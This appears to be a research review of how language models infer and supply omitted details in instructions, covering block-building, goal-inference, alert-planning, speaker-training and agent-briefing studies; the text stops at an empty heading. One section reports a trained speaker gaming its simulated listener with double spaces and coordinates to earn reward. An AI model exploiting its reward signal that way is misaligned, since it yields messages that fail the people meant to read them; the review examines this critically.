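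Suppose a speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for two blocks to the left of it, without naming a colour the second time. Most listeners would use blue again. They infer the colour from context, so the speaker can add "red ones, I mean" without contradicting the request. Changing the number two would contradict it, because the number is part of the literal meaning.

A listener who learns that a particular speaker's omissions don't follow the usual pattern can also stop drawing the inference without being told to. The listener should still trust what that speaker states outright.

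### When a speaker's omissions are unreliable

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn to do this. The models built structures on a grid, following 20 instructions from each of two speakers. Eight of each speaker's instructions were complete, and the other twelve left out either a colour or the number of blocks. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only if it matched the structure the model had just built. The other, Literal Lisa, left out a detail that matched the previous structure in only four of her twelve incomplete instructions. After every attempt, the model saw what the speaker had meant.

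In the first experiment, the models could not ask questions but rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Each model completed 30 sessions. The figures for Lisa cover cases where feedback had suggested the contextual reading was probably wrong.

| Model | Kept the contextual reading with Pia | Kept it with Lisa | Drop in certainty with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
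| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 |

Certainty dropped only for incomplete instructions. For complete instructions from either speaker, certainty stayed high in all three models, and they followed them correctly more than 95% of the time. So GPT and Gemini, at least, did not attribute the errors to Lisa's literal statements.

Claude seems to have learned the least, but it was probably right to keep the contextual reading. That reading was correct a third of the time with Lisa. The task used at least five colours, so if her other choices were spread evenly, any other colour would have been right at most a sixth of the time. The previous stack height was also right a third of the time, and because stacks could be two to five blocks high, each alternative would have been right about 22% of the time on the same assumption. A listener who can't ask should therefore keep the contextual reading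 but trust it less, and Claude was mistaken to stay almost as certain with Lisa as with Pia.

Naszádi and colleagues found that people respond this way in a reference game with 96 participants. One speaker picked true words at random, so the contextual reading was right two thirds of the time. People mostly kept that reading but became less certain of it as they gained experience with that speaker.

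In the block task, some people also kept the reading but were less certain of it, while others began to guess. Bila and colleagues report no human percentage to compare with the models' 70% to 92.4%, but they found that the gap in certainty between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions was wider for people than for any model.

### When asking is worth it

In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question used up 5. If p is the chance that the contextual reading is right, then:

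value of guessing = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of asking = 10 − 5 = 5

The second line assumes that the model builds correctly once it has the answer. The two values are equal when p is 0.75, so a model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. With Pia, guessing is worth nearly 10 points. With Lisa, p is one third and guessing loses 3.3 points on average. The model should therefore ask about all twelve of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's.

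None of the models did this. The points in the table follow from the published accuracy and question counts, which are averages over only four sessions per model.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

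A program that always copied the previous colour or number and never asked would have scored 240, more than any of the models. Asking about every missing detail would have scored 280, and asking only Lisa would have scored 340, minus a few points lost in finding out what she was like. Gemini came last despite asking about almost every missing detail, partly because it still built nearly six structures per session incorrectly.

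GPT-5.1's behaviour is the most surprising. It had lowered its certainty more than the other models when dealing with Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. Here too, a model seems to have the relevant information about its partner but doesn't act on it.

When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. In fact, both speakers left out the same amount. Someone who believed the models' explanation might reasonably ask a question whenever a detail was missing, which is close to what Gemini did.

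About half of the participants typed at least one question, and these 40 people asked Lisa an average of 7.4 questions and Pia 5.5. They had no points at stake and received no replies, so the comparison with the models is loose. The gap of about two questions is larger than Claude's gap of one, but four sessions are too few to establish that Claude was less sensitive to the difference between Lisa and Pia.

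Other research suggests that people also adapt to individual speakers when they listen. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus argue that listeners adjust how much detail they expect from a particular speaker. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) studied a faster inference, in which people who hear "the big" tend to look at a big glass that has a smaller one for comparison. They cite evidence that this inference also depends on how competent the speaker seems.

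Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that people adapted quickly in two kinds of experiment, but in different ways, partly because they differed in their prior beliefs and in how readily they generalised from one speaker to another. Gemini generalised too much in the certainty experiment. After dealing with Lisa, it kept treating Pia as untrustworthy, which few people did.

### Learning from what the speaker does

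A listener can fill in missing details from the speaker's actions as well as from the previous structure. Someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives" probably wants three of each.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that makes this inference. It assumes that the speaker has a goal and a joint plan for both partners, carries out their own part and mentions only some of the steps they want from the assistant. CLIPS works backwards from what it sees and hears:

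P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

For each possible plan, a planning program estimates how likely the speaker's actions would be, and a language model estimates how likely the speaker's words would be as a summary of some of the plan's steps. The assistant then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals, so it can help before it is certain what the speaker wants.

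Suppose a person asks for "a red key" while walking left. The gem on the left is behind two red doors, each needing its own key, and the gem on the right is behind one. Both gems are equally likely goals at first. The person might make this request with probability 0.3 if they want the left gem and 0.6 if they want the right one, because only the right gem needs exactly one red key. Based on the request alone, the left gem has a 33% chance of being the goal. But the person would walk left with probability 0.9 if they wanted the left gem and 0.2 if they wanted the right one. Multiplying the probabilities for each gem gives 0.27 for the left and 0.12 for the right, so the left gem's chance rises to 69%. The assistant should probably bring two keys, since carrying an unneeded key takes less effort than making a second trip.

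CLIPS leaves its own past actions out of the calculation. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person's plan needed no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four possible gems, and 100 people each judged 15 of the puzzles.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the best help identified |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
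| People | 0.67 | 85% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 26% |

A literal assistant that satisfied the request in the most efficient way identified only 54% of the best ways to help. CLIPS's judgements correlated closely with people's, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping. In 25 household tasks, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

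The tests suited CLIPS well because a program played the person and followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS checked every possible goal, which would take too long in a less restricted setting, and it could not ask questions. GPT-4V is an early vision model and received only the last frame of the animation that people watched. Its score of 0.29 is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems, but this is weak evidence about current models.

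Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave language models a similar task without a separate planner. They adapted the puzzles into 20 scenarios, of which eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. One prompt explained the game with two solved problems. The other had seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wanted even if the instruction was unclear.

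| | Goal identified with two solved problems | Goal identified with seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80.4% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two stronger models performed comparably to people when given worked examples. But the 52 participants received only the information in the weaker prompt, and every model did worse than the participants with that prompt. There were 20 scenarios, so each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, and only GPT-4o's improvement was statistically significant. That improvement shows that GPT-4o could often make the inference once a prompt spelled out how.

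Many errors came from carrying out only the literal request. In one scenario, the person stood by a red door and asked for "a red key for this door", but a second red door also blocked the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearest key and wrongly stated that walls made the other key inaccessible. People had the most trouble with a scenario containing two red keys, one locked behind a blue door. They identified the goal in that scenario only 56% of the time.

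The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. With the weaker prompt, GPT-4o's scores match those it would get by labelling all 20 unclear. Even with the worked examples, it labelled five of the eight clear instructions as unclear. An agent that asked a question whenever it judged an instruction unclear would ask far too many.

### Filling gaps with only the Directors' words

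Directors in the block task cannot touch anything, so the Builder cannot learn from watching them. VanderHoeven and colleagues used the CRAFT simulator to test how well a Builder can work from the Directors' messages and the board. Each game lasted 20 turns, and some began with a layer or a wall already in place. The table shows the average share of the target structure, in percentage points, that the agents added when the same model played every role.

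| Who can see the target | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Builder alone sees all three views | 62.4 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Builder and Directors all see all three views | 10.1 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Each Director sees only one view | 5.8 | 6.5 | not tested |

The lone Builder also had a list of verified moves, so the gap between the first two rows does not come from communication alone. The further drop from separating the views is clear for GPT-5.4-mini but smaller than the margin of error for GPT-4.1-mini.

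With separate views and no special instructions for the Builder, the gain ranged from about 6 to 8 points across pairings of these two models. Eight points is roughly two spaces in a typical target, which is very little for 20 turns.

In the 200 games that VanderHoeven and colleagues ran to collect training data, GPT-4.1-mini added 28 points from an empty board but only 3 when the first layer was already complete. When the board started with two complete layers, it lost 5 points, so the agents must have undone correct work. This looks like the over-correction in the original CRAFT games, although nothing on these boards needed correcting at the start.

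### Asking the Builder to read between the lines

VanderHoeven and colleagues tried to change how the Builder interpreted messages by adding instructions to its prompt. The literal version told the Builder to take each message at face value. The pragmatic version told it to infer what it could and consider which Director had been most informative, whether anything was false or off-topic, and whether any wording was unclear.

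They also tested a tool that let the Builder try out moves before acting. The tool interpreted each Director's instruction separately and estimated how much closer it would bring the board to the target. In each cell, the first number is the gain in points with the tool and the second is the gain without it, averaged over 40 games.

| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini in all roles | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, GPT-4.1-mini Builder | GPT-5.4-mini in all roles |
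|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 / 1.4 | 7.9 / 5.4 | 6.5 / 3.6 |
| Literal | 6.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.8 / 3.9 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 / −0.1 | 8.4 / 4.7 | 8.3 / 2.5 |

The pragmatic prompt made a borderline significant difference in one case, when GPT-4.1-mini played every role with the tool (p ≈ 0.05). It made no clear difference when GPT-5.4-mini gave the instructions. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1-mini normally takes messages from copies of itself literally, while GPT-5.4-mini writes messages that even a literal listener can follow.

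One borderline result is weak support for that conclusion. Without the tool, the pragmatic prompt did slightly worse than the standard one in all three pairings. The researchers also tried two other wordings on a smaller set of structures, again with GPT-4.1-mini in every role. With the tool, one pragmatic wording scored 6.8 points to its literal counterpart's 4.5, but the other scored 4.8 to its counterpart's 9.3. The benefit may depend more on the wording than on whether the prompt is literal or pragmatic.

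The tool had a more consistent effect. It increased the average gain in all nine comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe it as an approximation of what a pragmatic listener should do. But a pragmatic listener has to infer the speaker's meaning without seeing the target, whereas the tool's estimate of progress towards the target presumably depends on knowing it. The Builder can learn from the tool that an instruction is wrong even if nothing in the wording shows it. Some of the tool's benefit therefore probably comes from hinting at the answer, much as the list of verified moves does.

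A tool without this advantage could show the Builder which moves are illegal and what board each interpretation would produce, without scoring progress. If the gains remained, they would be better evidence that exploring interpretations helps.

The older GPT-4o-mini did worse as the Builder, adding 4.7 points with the tool and 2.1 without it under the standard prompt. It sometimes spent an entire game placing and removing the same block.

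### Training the Directors

VanderHoeven and colleagues also trained small open models to give better instructions. They made 6,201 pairs of messages from the 200 games. Each pair came from a single turn and contained one message the Builder had acted on and one it had not. They first trained the models to imitate the messages the Builder had acted on, then used two methods, DPO and IPO, to make the models more likely to write those messages than the others.

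IPO training more than doubled the share of Qwen3.5-9B's messages that referred to the right layer, from 34% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and from 23% with the stricter GPT-5.4-mini.

Better messages did not reliably lead to better structures. When GPT-5.4-mini was the Builder, most effects of training were within the margin of error. With GPT-4.1-mini, imitation alone often made results slightly worse, and DPO raised them again under some prompts. VanderHoeven and colleagues call DPO's gains fragile and report that the other two methods often hindered building. After IPO, games with Llama 3.1-8B as the Directors got stuck in repeated corrections of the same few blocks.

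The choice of training examples may explain part of this. A message counted as good if the Builder acted on it, even if the move was wrong. The Builder had used the tool to choose among three messages, which should have favoured useful ones, but when all three were bad, the best of them still became a training example.

### What happens when an instruction breaks a maxim

VanderHoeven and colleagues base their predictions on their distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable failures. They expect false or irrelevant instructions to lead to failed moves. Incomplete, ambiguous or overly long instructions should usually lead to a move, though not always the right one, and a more capable Builder should handle them better.

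They tested these predictions with the trained and untrained Qwen3.5-9B Directors and GPT-5.4-mini.

- **Quality.** A judge model checked whether each message had the right block, size and layer. Moves were more likely to succeed when more of these details were right (p < 0.001), and size seemed to matter most. But the correlation between the number of correct details and how correct the move was came to only 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the Builder.
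- **Relation.** Some Directors kept giving instructions after their own wall was complete. When the Builder followed one of these instead of another Director's message, its success rate fell from 73% to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 82% to 65% for GPT-5.4-mini.
- **Quantity.** The researchers used message length to detect excess information. They report a significant effect for GPT-4.1-mini and none for GPT-5.4-mini. The direction of the effect is doubtful, however, because across all the Directors, GPT-4.1-mini failed slightly less often after longer messages.
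- **Manner.** Some Directors gave two instructions in one turn. This made almost no difference to removals, which succeeded at least 98% of the time on average with either Builder.

The researchers rank the damage in this order, from quality down to manner. They base the ranking on statistical significance, which depends on sample size as well as effect size. The test of quality used individual moves, while the test of relation compared averages for only five Director models. A drop of 17 to 25 points in the success rate looks more serious than a correlation of 0.06, although the two measures are hard to compare. The evidence supports the simpler conclusion that inaccurate and irrelevant instructions do more harm than long or double ones.

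Two of the tests also don't match their maxims well. Length doesn't show whether a message gives the Builder what it needs, since a long message may contain exactly that and a short one may omit it. Two instructions in one message can each be clear, so they don't test ambiguity the way "the middle one" would.

The success rate probably understates the harm from irrelevant instructions, because any legal move counts as a success, even one that undoes correct work by taking the top block off a finished wall. When GPT-5.4-mini tried to remove a block at the request of a Director whose wall was complete, the move succeeded 54% of the time, and some of these successes may have done more damage than the failures.

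The comparison between Builders is a better fit for the prediction about capability. The newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, was much better at finding a move it could make. About 23% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves failed or ended in a question, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4-mini. But the newer model was hardly better at finding the right move, as the share of moves with the highest correctness scores rose from 24.7% to 25.8%. A better grasp of the game's rules would produce the same pattern, so the improvement need not reflect better inference about the Directors.

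### How much the theorem proves

VanderHoeven and colleagues also offer a proof that an instruction is fully actionable only if it follows all of Grice's maxims. As described earlier, the instruction has to pass two tests. Everything it asserts must be true in the Director's view, with at least some of it not yet true of the board, and the following ratio must equal 1:

|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ M|

U is the set of facts the instruction asserts on every reading, D is the set of facts in the Director's view, and M is the set of facts in D still missing from the board. Vertical bars denote the number of facts in a set.

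If an instruction passes the first test, all of U is inside D, so the numerator is the number of facts in U. The ratio can then equal 1 only if U also contains all of M, which means the Director has to state everything that is still missing.

This is why a correct request that covers one of nine missing facts scores only 1/9. Reciting all nine would score 1, even though the Builder can move only one block per turn. The proof in the appendix uses a version of M that leaves out anything the Director has already mentioned. Under that version, a Director who gives one correct instruction per turn would score 1/9, 1/8, 1/7 and so on up to 1, although each instruction is equally useful to the Builder.

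The second test adds little besides this demand for completeness. In the proof, unnecessary details lower the ratio only if they include something outside the Director's view, but a message with such details has already failed the first test. Unnecessary details that are true don't lower the ratio. Similarly, an extra reading of an ambiguous instruction counts against it only if that reading is false.

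One kind of ambiguous instruction passes both tests. Suppose a Director's wall lacks only two small red blocks, one at each end of the top layer, and the Director says "add the red block on top". Both readings are true, and together they cover everything that is missing, so the ratio is 1. The instruction breaks the maxim of manner but is fully actionable by the paper's definition, which contradicts the theorem. The ambiguity is harmless because the Builder can add either block.

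Much of the rest follows from the definitions. VanderHoeven and colleagues define quality as asserting only what is true in the Director's view, and relation as asserting something not yet true of the board. Together, these make up the first test. They define quantity as including everything that is missing and nothing false, which is what the second test requires. An instruction that follows these maxims passes the tests because the maxims and the tests state the same conditions.

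The appendix also has a version based on information theory, in which an instruction is actionable if it changes the listener's beliefs and reduces their uncertainty about the goal. The request that covers one fact in nine is actionable under this version but not under the first. If each missing fact is a colour with five equally likely values, the Builder starts with about 20.9 bits of uncertainty, and learning one colour reduces this to 18.6. VanderHoeven and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can still fall when an instruction breaks the maxim of quantity or manner, a claim that is more plausible than the original theorem but weaker.

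Their claim that a false instruction cannot lead towards the goal is also too strong. In the proof, one false detail breaks the maxim of quality. But a message with the right size and colour and the wrong layer still contains useful information, and a Builder can often work out the layer from the board. In the experiments, messages with the right size led to successful moves 60% to 70% of the time, whether or not the colour was also right.

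The experiments used judges, message length and similar stand-ins instead of the ratio, so these problems don't affect their results. For a Builder who makes one move per turn, a more useful test would be whether the message and the board together identify at least one legal move that brings the structure closer to the target. A single correct request would pass, and so would a request with a missing colour that the Builder could reliably infer.

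## Training and design that improve instructions

A Director can safely leave out a colour only if it knows the Builder will infer it. A system can make that judgement explicitly each time it speaks, or it can be trained to make it implicitly. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the explicit approach on people working under time pressure.

### Leaving out what the user already knows

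The 114 participants each supervised four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, six per drone, such as battery level and altitude. During each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and the participant had to click on each one. The screen didn't highlight the problems, so participants had to read the numbers or listen to a voice assistant. A briefing before each scene covered either about 75% or about 30% of the coming problems.

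The standard assistant announced each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other assistant was a planner that extends the RSA speaker to a changing scene. It estimates what the user believes about each number, predicts how each possible alert would change those beliefs, and picks the sequence of alerts that should leave them most accurate. If the briefing mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner may say only "battery low". Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and short ones 1.7, so replacing three full alerts with short ones freed enough time for another full one.

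| | Planner | Standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a thin briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after a good briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes in which users found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

After a thin briefing, users of the planner also responded about half a second sooner. After a good briefing, the differences in detection and speed were both small enough to be due to chance. Users of the planner did not report more mental effort or frustration, although they had to work out part of each short message themselves. Their beliefs about the scene were no more accurate after it ended.

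People understood the short alerts well. Their first click was on a correct problem 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected of a listener who relied on the words alone. They took 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a short alert ended than after a full one, but they still responded half a second sooner overall because the alert was much shorter. The scoring was generous, since a short alert could refer to several problems and one correct click was enough. When an alert covered two problems, people caught both 70% of the time.

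In earlier simulations, the planner helped most when the listener already knew the most, because such a listener can fill in the most gaps. But in tests with people, the less-informed users gained the most, probably because the planner was better at choosing which problems to mention. It announced 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3% for the standard assistant.

A thin briefing left out 70% of the problems and a good one 25%. If the standard assistant covered the same share of problems after either kind of briefing, users would have had no warning of about 43% of problems after a thin briefing and 15% after a good one. With the planner, those figures would be about 4% and 1.5%. The planner could therefore help far more after a thin briefing. It also reserved time to announce late problems. Of the problems that began in the last two steps, users caught 89.5%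 with the planner and 47.3% with the standard assistant, which announced none of them.

The benefit may therefore come more from the choice of alerts than from their shorter wording. Das and colleagues point out that the choice, timing and wording of the alerts varied together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Testing an assistant that announced the unbriefed problems first, but always in full, would help separate the effect of wording from the others.

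The planner's model of the listener was also accurate because the experimenters controlled the briefing. Outside the laboratory, an assistant would have to guess what a user had noticed and remembered. If it guessed wrong, "battery low" could be an ambiguous warning instead of a useful shortcut.

### Rewarding words that guide the listener's eyes

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* trained a speaker using a simulated listener. The listener was a model trained on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they heard an object in a photograph described. It learned to predict where a person would look after each word. The speaker, a vision-language model called Molmo, described objects to this listener and earned rewards based on the predicted gaze.

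One version rewarded each word for bringing the gaze closer to the target:

reward for a word = (distance before the word − distance after it) / starting distance

If the gaze starts 200 pixels from a man in a pink shirt and the word "pink" moves it to within 50 pixels, "pink" gets a reward of 0.75. If the next word is "cotton" and the gaze does not move, "cotton" gets no reward. A second version gave every word in a description the same reward if the gaze reached the target at any point. For comparison, other speakers trained with an ordinary listener model, which only pointed to the object it predicted the speaker meant.

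The researchers tested the speakers on human listeners, with these results:

| Speaker | Listeners found the object | Words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, rewarded for getting closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze, rewarded for reaching the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary listener, rewarded for success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

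Different speakers achieved the two main gains, 80.0% success and 4.0 words. The speaker that used 4.0 words was no more successful than before training, and the speaker that reached 80.0% still used 9.5 words. Both are improvements, but people did much better on both measures at once.

Gaze training may not be necessary to make descriptions shorter and keep them effective. In tests with a machine listener, a small penalty for each added token cut the success-trained speaker's descriptions from 19.7 words to 9.5, while its success rate fell only from 61.9% to 61.1%. A copy of Molmo that learned to imitate roughly 88 human descriptions used only 3.3 words and succeeded 60.3% of the time, making it both briefer and more successful than every gaze-trained speaker. Adding gaze training afterwards made this copy worse. However, the human examples came from the same collection as many of the test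 pictures, and the researchers did not test these versions with people.

The method also transferred poorly to two other vision-language models. Rewarding them for bringing the gaze closer reduced their success with the machine listener from 28.3% to 20.5% for one and from 31.8% to 29.4% for the other. The researchers attribute this partly to reusing settings they had chosen for Molmo.

### Rewarding success and brevity together

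Molmo described each object as if for the first time. People shorten their descriptions when they return to the same object, as the tangram players did with "the ice skater". Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to shorten theirs too in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Their speaker model described each of four pictures five times during a game, with the earlier descriptions and guesses still in its context.

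At each turn in training, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions and a listener model guessed from each. The shortest one that led to a correct guess became the preferred example over any that failed or was longer. If the candidates have nine, six, three and two words, and only the two-word one fails, the three-word description is preferred to the others. Rewarding success alone would teach the speaker to avoid the two-word description but give it no reason to choose three words over nine, while rewarding brevity alone would favour the two-word description even though it failed.

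When the trained speaker played with human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, and success rose by 16%. Over a game with tangram figures, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker increasingly reused words from its earlier descriptions, and by the end people responded to it faster than to speakers without this training. The effect was weaker with a different base model, whose messages shortened by 13.4% in games with a simulated listener.

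The speaker that learned only from success was more accurate than the combined version, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. The speaker that learned only from brevity wrote short messages, and a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy with them was close to chance. Vaduguru and colleagues did not test that version on people.

### Codes that suit only the training partner

A speaker trained with one listener may produce messages that work only because of that listener's quirks. In the gaze study, one speaker trained with the ordinary listener put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions and sometimes split words. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the simulated listener more chances to find the target. The stray spaces disrupted the speech synthesiser that read the descriptions to people. Another speaker occasionally sent picture coordinates, which its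 listener could interpret but a person could not.

Testing a speaker on a second model does not always show whether its training will help people. The double-spacing speaker raised the success of a machine listener it had never trained with from 45.7% to 52.1%. With people, it scored 73.9%, slightly below the untrained speaker's 75.2%.

If the speaker and listener learn together, their words can drift away from their ordinary meanings. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) notes that keeping the listener fixed largely prevents this drift, although a speaker can still exploit the listener's oddities.

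Their own experiments show that the cost term also shapes the speaker's language. A small model, the speaker, summarised a passage for a listener model, which had to answer a question from the summary alone. The speaker received a higher reward when the answer was closer to the correct one. Adding a penalty for length led the speaker to drop small grammatical words. Instead penalising text to which the listener model assigned low probability kept the grammar close to that of the original model. Counting words is therefore a risky way to measure the listener's effort, because a missing "on" or "under" could easily ruin a building instruction.

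Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker is partly protected from using one partner's shorthand with another, because its agreed phrases exist only in the conversation. A new partner starts with an empty history and receives full descriptions. A group is harder to handle if someone joins halfway through and has never heard the full descriptions. The study did not test this case, since every game had the same listener throughout. Training with several different listeners would probably also help, because a trick would have to work on all of them to earn a consistent reward.

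### Checking an action before taking it

A system can also check what the speaker proposes without changing the speaker. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested this on a logic puzzle. Two agents on opposite sides of a table had to sort objects into four corner bins. Each knew only some of the rules (for example, that two objects belonged in the same bin) and could reach only its own side and the middle. On each turn, an agent could move an object, share a rule or ask about an object.

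The agent proposed four actions, and a program called a verifier chose the first valid one. The verifier checked whether the agent could reach the object, whether a message repeated known information and whether a placement fitted the known rules. It also combined rules, so if A belongs in the same row as B, and B in the same row as C, it inferred that A and C share a row. The verifier is designed to check moves against what the agent already knows, whereas CRAFT's list of verified moves depends on the hidden target.

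The table shows the share of puzzles that pairs of Llama 3.1 8B agents solved within 30 turns, after training on example games.

| What the agents could do | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share and ask freely | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask freely, but share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Share freely, but never ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 94.3% |

The silent agents did best, but the comparison is not quite even because they used a version of the model that did not write out its reasoning. They could also undo wrong placements, so they could keep guessing until they found the answer. A task that penalized wrong guesses would suit them less.

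Twelve students then played with the agents and solved every puzzle. Games with a silent agent took 1.86 times the optimal number of turns, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 times for games with agents that could communicate. The students tended to find silent agents, and agents that shared only when asked, more confusing.

The verifier could not make up for a mismatch in how the partners were able to communicate. When one agent could share information but not ask for it, and the other could share only when asked, they solved 41% of the puzzles. The second agent never shared its facts because the first could not ask for them.

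Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes agents can recover from invalid actions, which is often untrue outside a simulation. The puzzle also has exact rules that a program can combine. Checking whether a sentence in an open-ended conversation repeats something the partner already knows would be much harder.

### Learning to predict a partner's reasoning

The verifier checks a proposal without predicting what the partner will do. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make that prediction in vectors rather than words. Vectors are lists of numbers that the model uses internally. They argue that a written guess tends to commit the agent to one account of the partner, while vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

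Training used two copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different information. The partner wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers extracted ten of the vectors that the model had computed along the way. The main agent then had to predict those ten vectors from its own view alone:

loss = 1 − average similarity between the predicted and actual vectors

The loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. After training, the agent no longer needs the partner's reasoning. It first generates its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

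| Test | Untrained | Trained to predict in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking game, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Hanabi, a card game with hints, out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Questions about what the partner believes | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |

An agent that saw its partner's actual intentions and next action scored 117.7 in the cooking game, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible gain. ToM2Vec also raised the average score with partners it had not trained with, by 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 and by about 8 with Gemma 4. This is good evidence that the agent learned more than the habits of its own copy.

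The negotiation result is weaker. Sivakumaran and colleagues call the deal rate significantly higher than every alternative's, but simply prompting the model to think about its partner produced deals in 68% of games. A difference of three games in 100 is too small to support that claim.

Most of these tests measure what the agent does, not how well it words a message. Hanabi comes closest to measuring wording, because players see one another's cards but not their own and have to exchange limited hints. But its score also depends on interpreting hints and playing the right card. The method also requires the training partner's reasoning and a shared base model. Developers can't read the ten vectors to find out why an agent misjudged its partner, whereas they could read the written notes about colleagues that helped GPT-4o in the workplace conversations.

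### Briefing helper agents

When a lead agent delegates work, the brief is often all that the helper knows about the task. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which each helper starts with a fresh context and the lead agent can't watch it work.

Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its advice that each helper agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, helpers without this detail duplicated each other's work or left gaps. This is useful practical experience, but not a controlled comparison.

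A lead agent can have the necessary facts and still leave them out. The one in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) delegates coding to a helper that sees only what the lead writes in each request. The lead's own prompt specifies the format in which files will arrive, but it does not always pass on such details, or the domain rules and test conditions. The benchmark separates three causes of failure:

- **Hand-off loss.** The lead had the detail but never gave it to the helper.
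- **Elicitation gap.** The lead never obtained the detail in the first place.
- **Implementation error.** The helper received the detail and still got it wrong.

A longer brief can fix only the first problem. The second calls for asking whoever has the information, and the third calls for a better helper or a check on the helper's work.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of brief on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require several steps and tools. Helpers received only an instruction, the instruction with the lead agent's full context, or the instruction with a selection from that context. They did best with the selection. With 50 tasks, one more correct answer raises a score by two percentage points, so the result supports selective briefing but does not settle how much context to include.

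Ruan and colleagues also trained a lead agent on examples of good delegation and report an 11.5% improvement on GAIA. The examples covered how to divide the task, which tools to assign, and what to put in the brief, so better briefs may account for only part of the gain.

The same choice arises when the helper replies. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a helper that reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. It recommends this when a subtask produces a lot of text, most of it irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear what the helper should extract.

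However, a reply can be too short to convince the lead agent. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a helper correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead believed the year was 2022 and concluded the helper was wrong. Citing the source would have given the lead a reason to reconsider.

### Stopping repeated instructions

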